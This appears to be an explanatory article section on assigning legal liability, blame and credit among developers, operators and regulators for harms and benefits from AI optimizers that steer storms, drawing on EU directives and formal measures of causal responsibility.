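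Only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded by May 2025, and none had produced damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). Later that month, a German appeal court dismissed a claim by Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya, who wanted the energy company RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake. The judges found the risk to Lliuya's own house too low, but accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German law.

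### AI in European liability law

Somebody harmed by an optimizer would have to identify both the physical cause and the fault in the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, helps mainly with the software fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. The developer is therefore liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the developer was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

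Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. Another presumption covers cases of great technical or scientific complexity, where a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

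A presumption about a defect may do little for the town whose risk rose from 10 to 15 percent. It does not settle whether the storm would have come anyway, and an optimizer that sends a storm to a small town to spare a city may be working as its developer intended. If there is a defect, the town's risk must also be compared with its risk under a sound optimizer, rather than its risk if the storm had been left alone. If a sound optimizer would have raised the risk to 13 percent, the defect added only two percentage points, and the lower bound on the probability that it caused the flood is 1 − 13/15, or about 13 percent.

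The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so investors who lost money in a crash set off by a trading program could not claim under it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue anyone who had been careless with an AI system, including its operator. Courts could have presumed that a company's carelessness led to what the AI system did. Claimants would still have had to prove that what the system did caused their damage, which is the hard part when the system has nudged a storm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National law therefore still governs most claims against operators.

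### Dividing blame among developer, operator and authorising body

When several parties contribute to a harm, the shares attributed to them under the but-for test can total more than 100 percent. Luo and colleagues use lung cancer as an example. In one set of data, the risk was 0.12 percent for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 percent for smoking alone, 0.67 percent for asbestos alone and 4.51 percent for both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, smoking was a but-for cause in 85 percent of the cases among people exposed to both, and asbestos in 79 percent. These shares total 164 percent because many of the cases required both exposures and are therefore counted twice.

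Luo and colleagues divide the responsibility equally wherever both factors played a part. Let r₀ be the risk with neither factor, r_A and r_B the risks with one, and r_AB the risk with both. The share that belongs to A is

(r_AB + r_A − r_B − r₀) / (2 × r_AB).

Smoking gets 52 percent, asbestos 46 percent, and background risk the remaining 3 percent or so. For each factor, the formula averages the risk it adds when it comes first and the risk it adds when it comes second, then divides by the total risk.

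Suppose a developer supplied the town's optimizer with a flaw in it, and the operator skipped a check that would usually have caught the flaw. The flood risk is 10 percent with neither mistake, 11 percent with the flaw alone, 10 percent with the skipped check alone and 15 percent with both. The developer's share is (15 + 11 − 10 − 10)/30, or 20 percent, and the operator's is about 13 percent. Of a loss of 100 million, the developer would pay 20 million and the operator about 13 million. Together they would pay a third of the loss, the same as under proportional liability.

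Other measures describe how decisive each party was. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that a party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a panel of 11 regulators approves an intervention by six votes to five, each of the six could have blocked it by switching sides, so each has a degree of 1. If the vote is unanimous, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

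Du and Chen stress that these degrees need not add up to one, so a court cannot use them as shares to divide a bill. In the six-to-five vote they add up to six. They also depend on the facts, not on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given its own information. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman bears all the responsibility, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

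Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner developed this idea further in 2018. In their definition, blameworthiness starts from how much the party believed its action would raise the probability of the harm, compared with an alternative. In a hypothetical case, everyone agrees that the town's risk without the nudge is 10 percent. The developer's tests put the risk with the nudge at 15 percent, but the developer tells the operator it is 11 percent, and the operator writes 10 percent on the permit application.

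| Party | Risk it expected with the nudge | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 15% | 0.05 |
| Operator | 11% | 0.01 |
| Authorising body | 10% | 0 |

The definition then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more. It multiplies the blame by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and a larger N makes cost matter less. If leaving the storm alone would have cost 100 million more and N is 500 million, the developer's blame falls from 0.05 to 0.04. Choosing N is still a moral judgement because the theory does not determine it, but the formula makes that judgement precise.

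Taken literally, the table also rewards an authorising body for not asking questions. The law usually addresses this by judging a party on what it ought to have known. If a routine check would have revealed the 15 percent, the authorising body's score should be 0.05 as well. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tried such definitions on small problems, like two people throwing rocks at a bottle.

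None of these measures distinguishes a system that helps nearly everyone a little from one that rescues many people and injures others. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson addressed this in 2022 by defining harm as the amount by which a person ends up worse off than they would have been under a default action. In their example, half of all patients recover without treatment. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either drug, 80 percent of patients survive, but half of those the second drug kills, or 10 percent of all patients, would have recovered without it.

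Of two weather nudges that each cut a city's flood risk from 30 to 20 percent, one might cause no floods, while the other causes floods in 14 of 100 storms and prevents them in 24. A developer who trains an optimizer only on total damage does not train it to prefer the safer nudge, and should share the blame for the floods that result. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm from the system's score. Calculating the penalty requires an estimate of how often the same storm would flood the city both with and without the nudge, which only a simulation can supply. The penalty also depends on the default action used for comparison. If the default is last year's nudge instead of no nudge, the same action may count as harmless.

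### Paying for a change in risk

The rules for blame work equally well for credit. An operator who owes 5 million for raising a town's flood risk from 10 to 15 percent should earn 5 million for lowering it from 15 to 10, whether or not the town then floods. If the client instead paid a bonus each time the town stayed dry, the operator would earn it 90 percent of the time with a useful intervention and 85 percent of the time with a useless one, so nearly all of the money would reward luck.

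Credit also has to be divided. Luo and colleagues mention that it is common in online advertising to give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, although earlier ones may have made that click more likely. Similarly, if an optimizer acts the day before an expected flood and the town stays dry, it could be credited with protection that a new flood wall provided. The formula for smoking and asbestos would divide the credit more fairly if r stood for the probability that the town stays dry with the wall, the optimizer's nudge, both or neither.

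Cloud-seeding clients should likewise pay for the estimated extra water, not for all the rain. Rainmaker says it produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of water in Alaska and presents this as a proof of concept. Suppose a client hires such a company, a randomised trial has shown that its method adds 5 percent, and a seeded storm brings 30 percent more rain than forecast. The client should pay for the 5 percent, and should pay the same rate if the next seeded storm is disappointing.

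For a steered storm, the operator's payment should equal the net reduction in expected damage across all the places the nudge affects. In the example of the city and the small town, that is 100 million minus 28 million, or 72 million, and the 28 million should go to the town. An operator paid entirely on estimates would have a reason to exploit errors in the model that produces them. The client can limit this by using an independent model and withholding part of each payment until there are enough holdouts to show whether the estimates were right.
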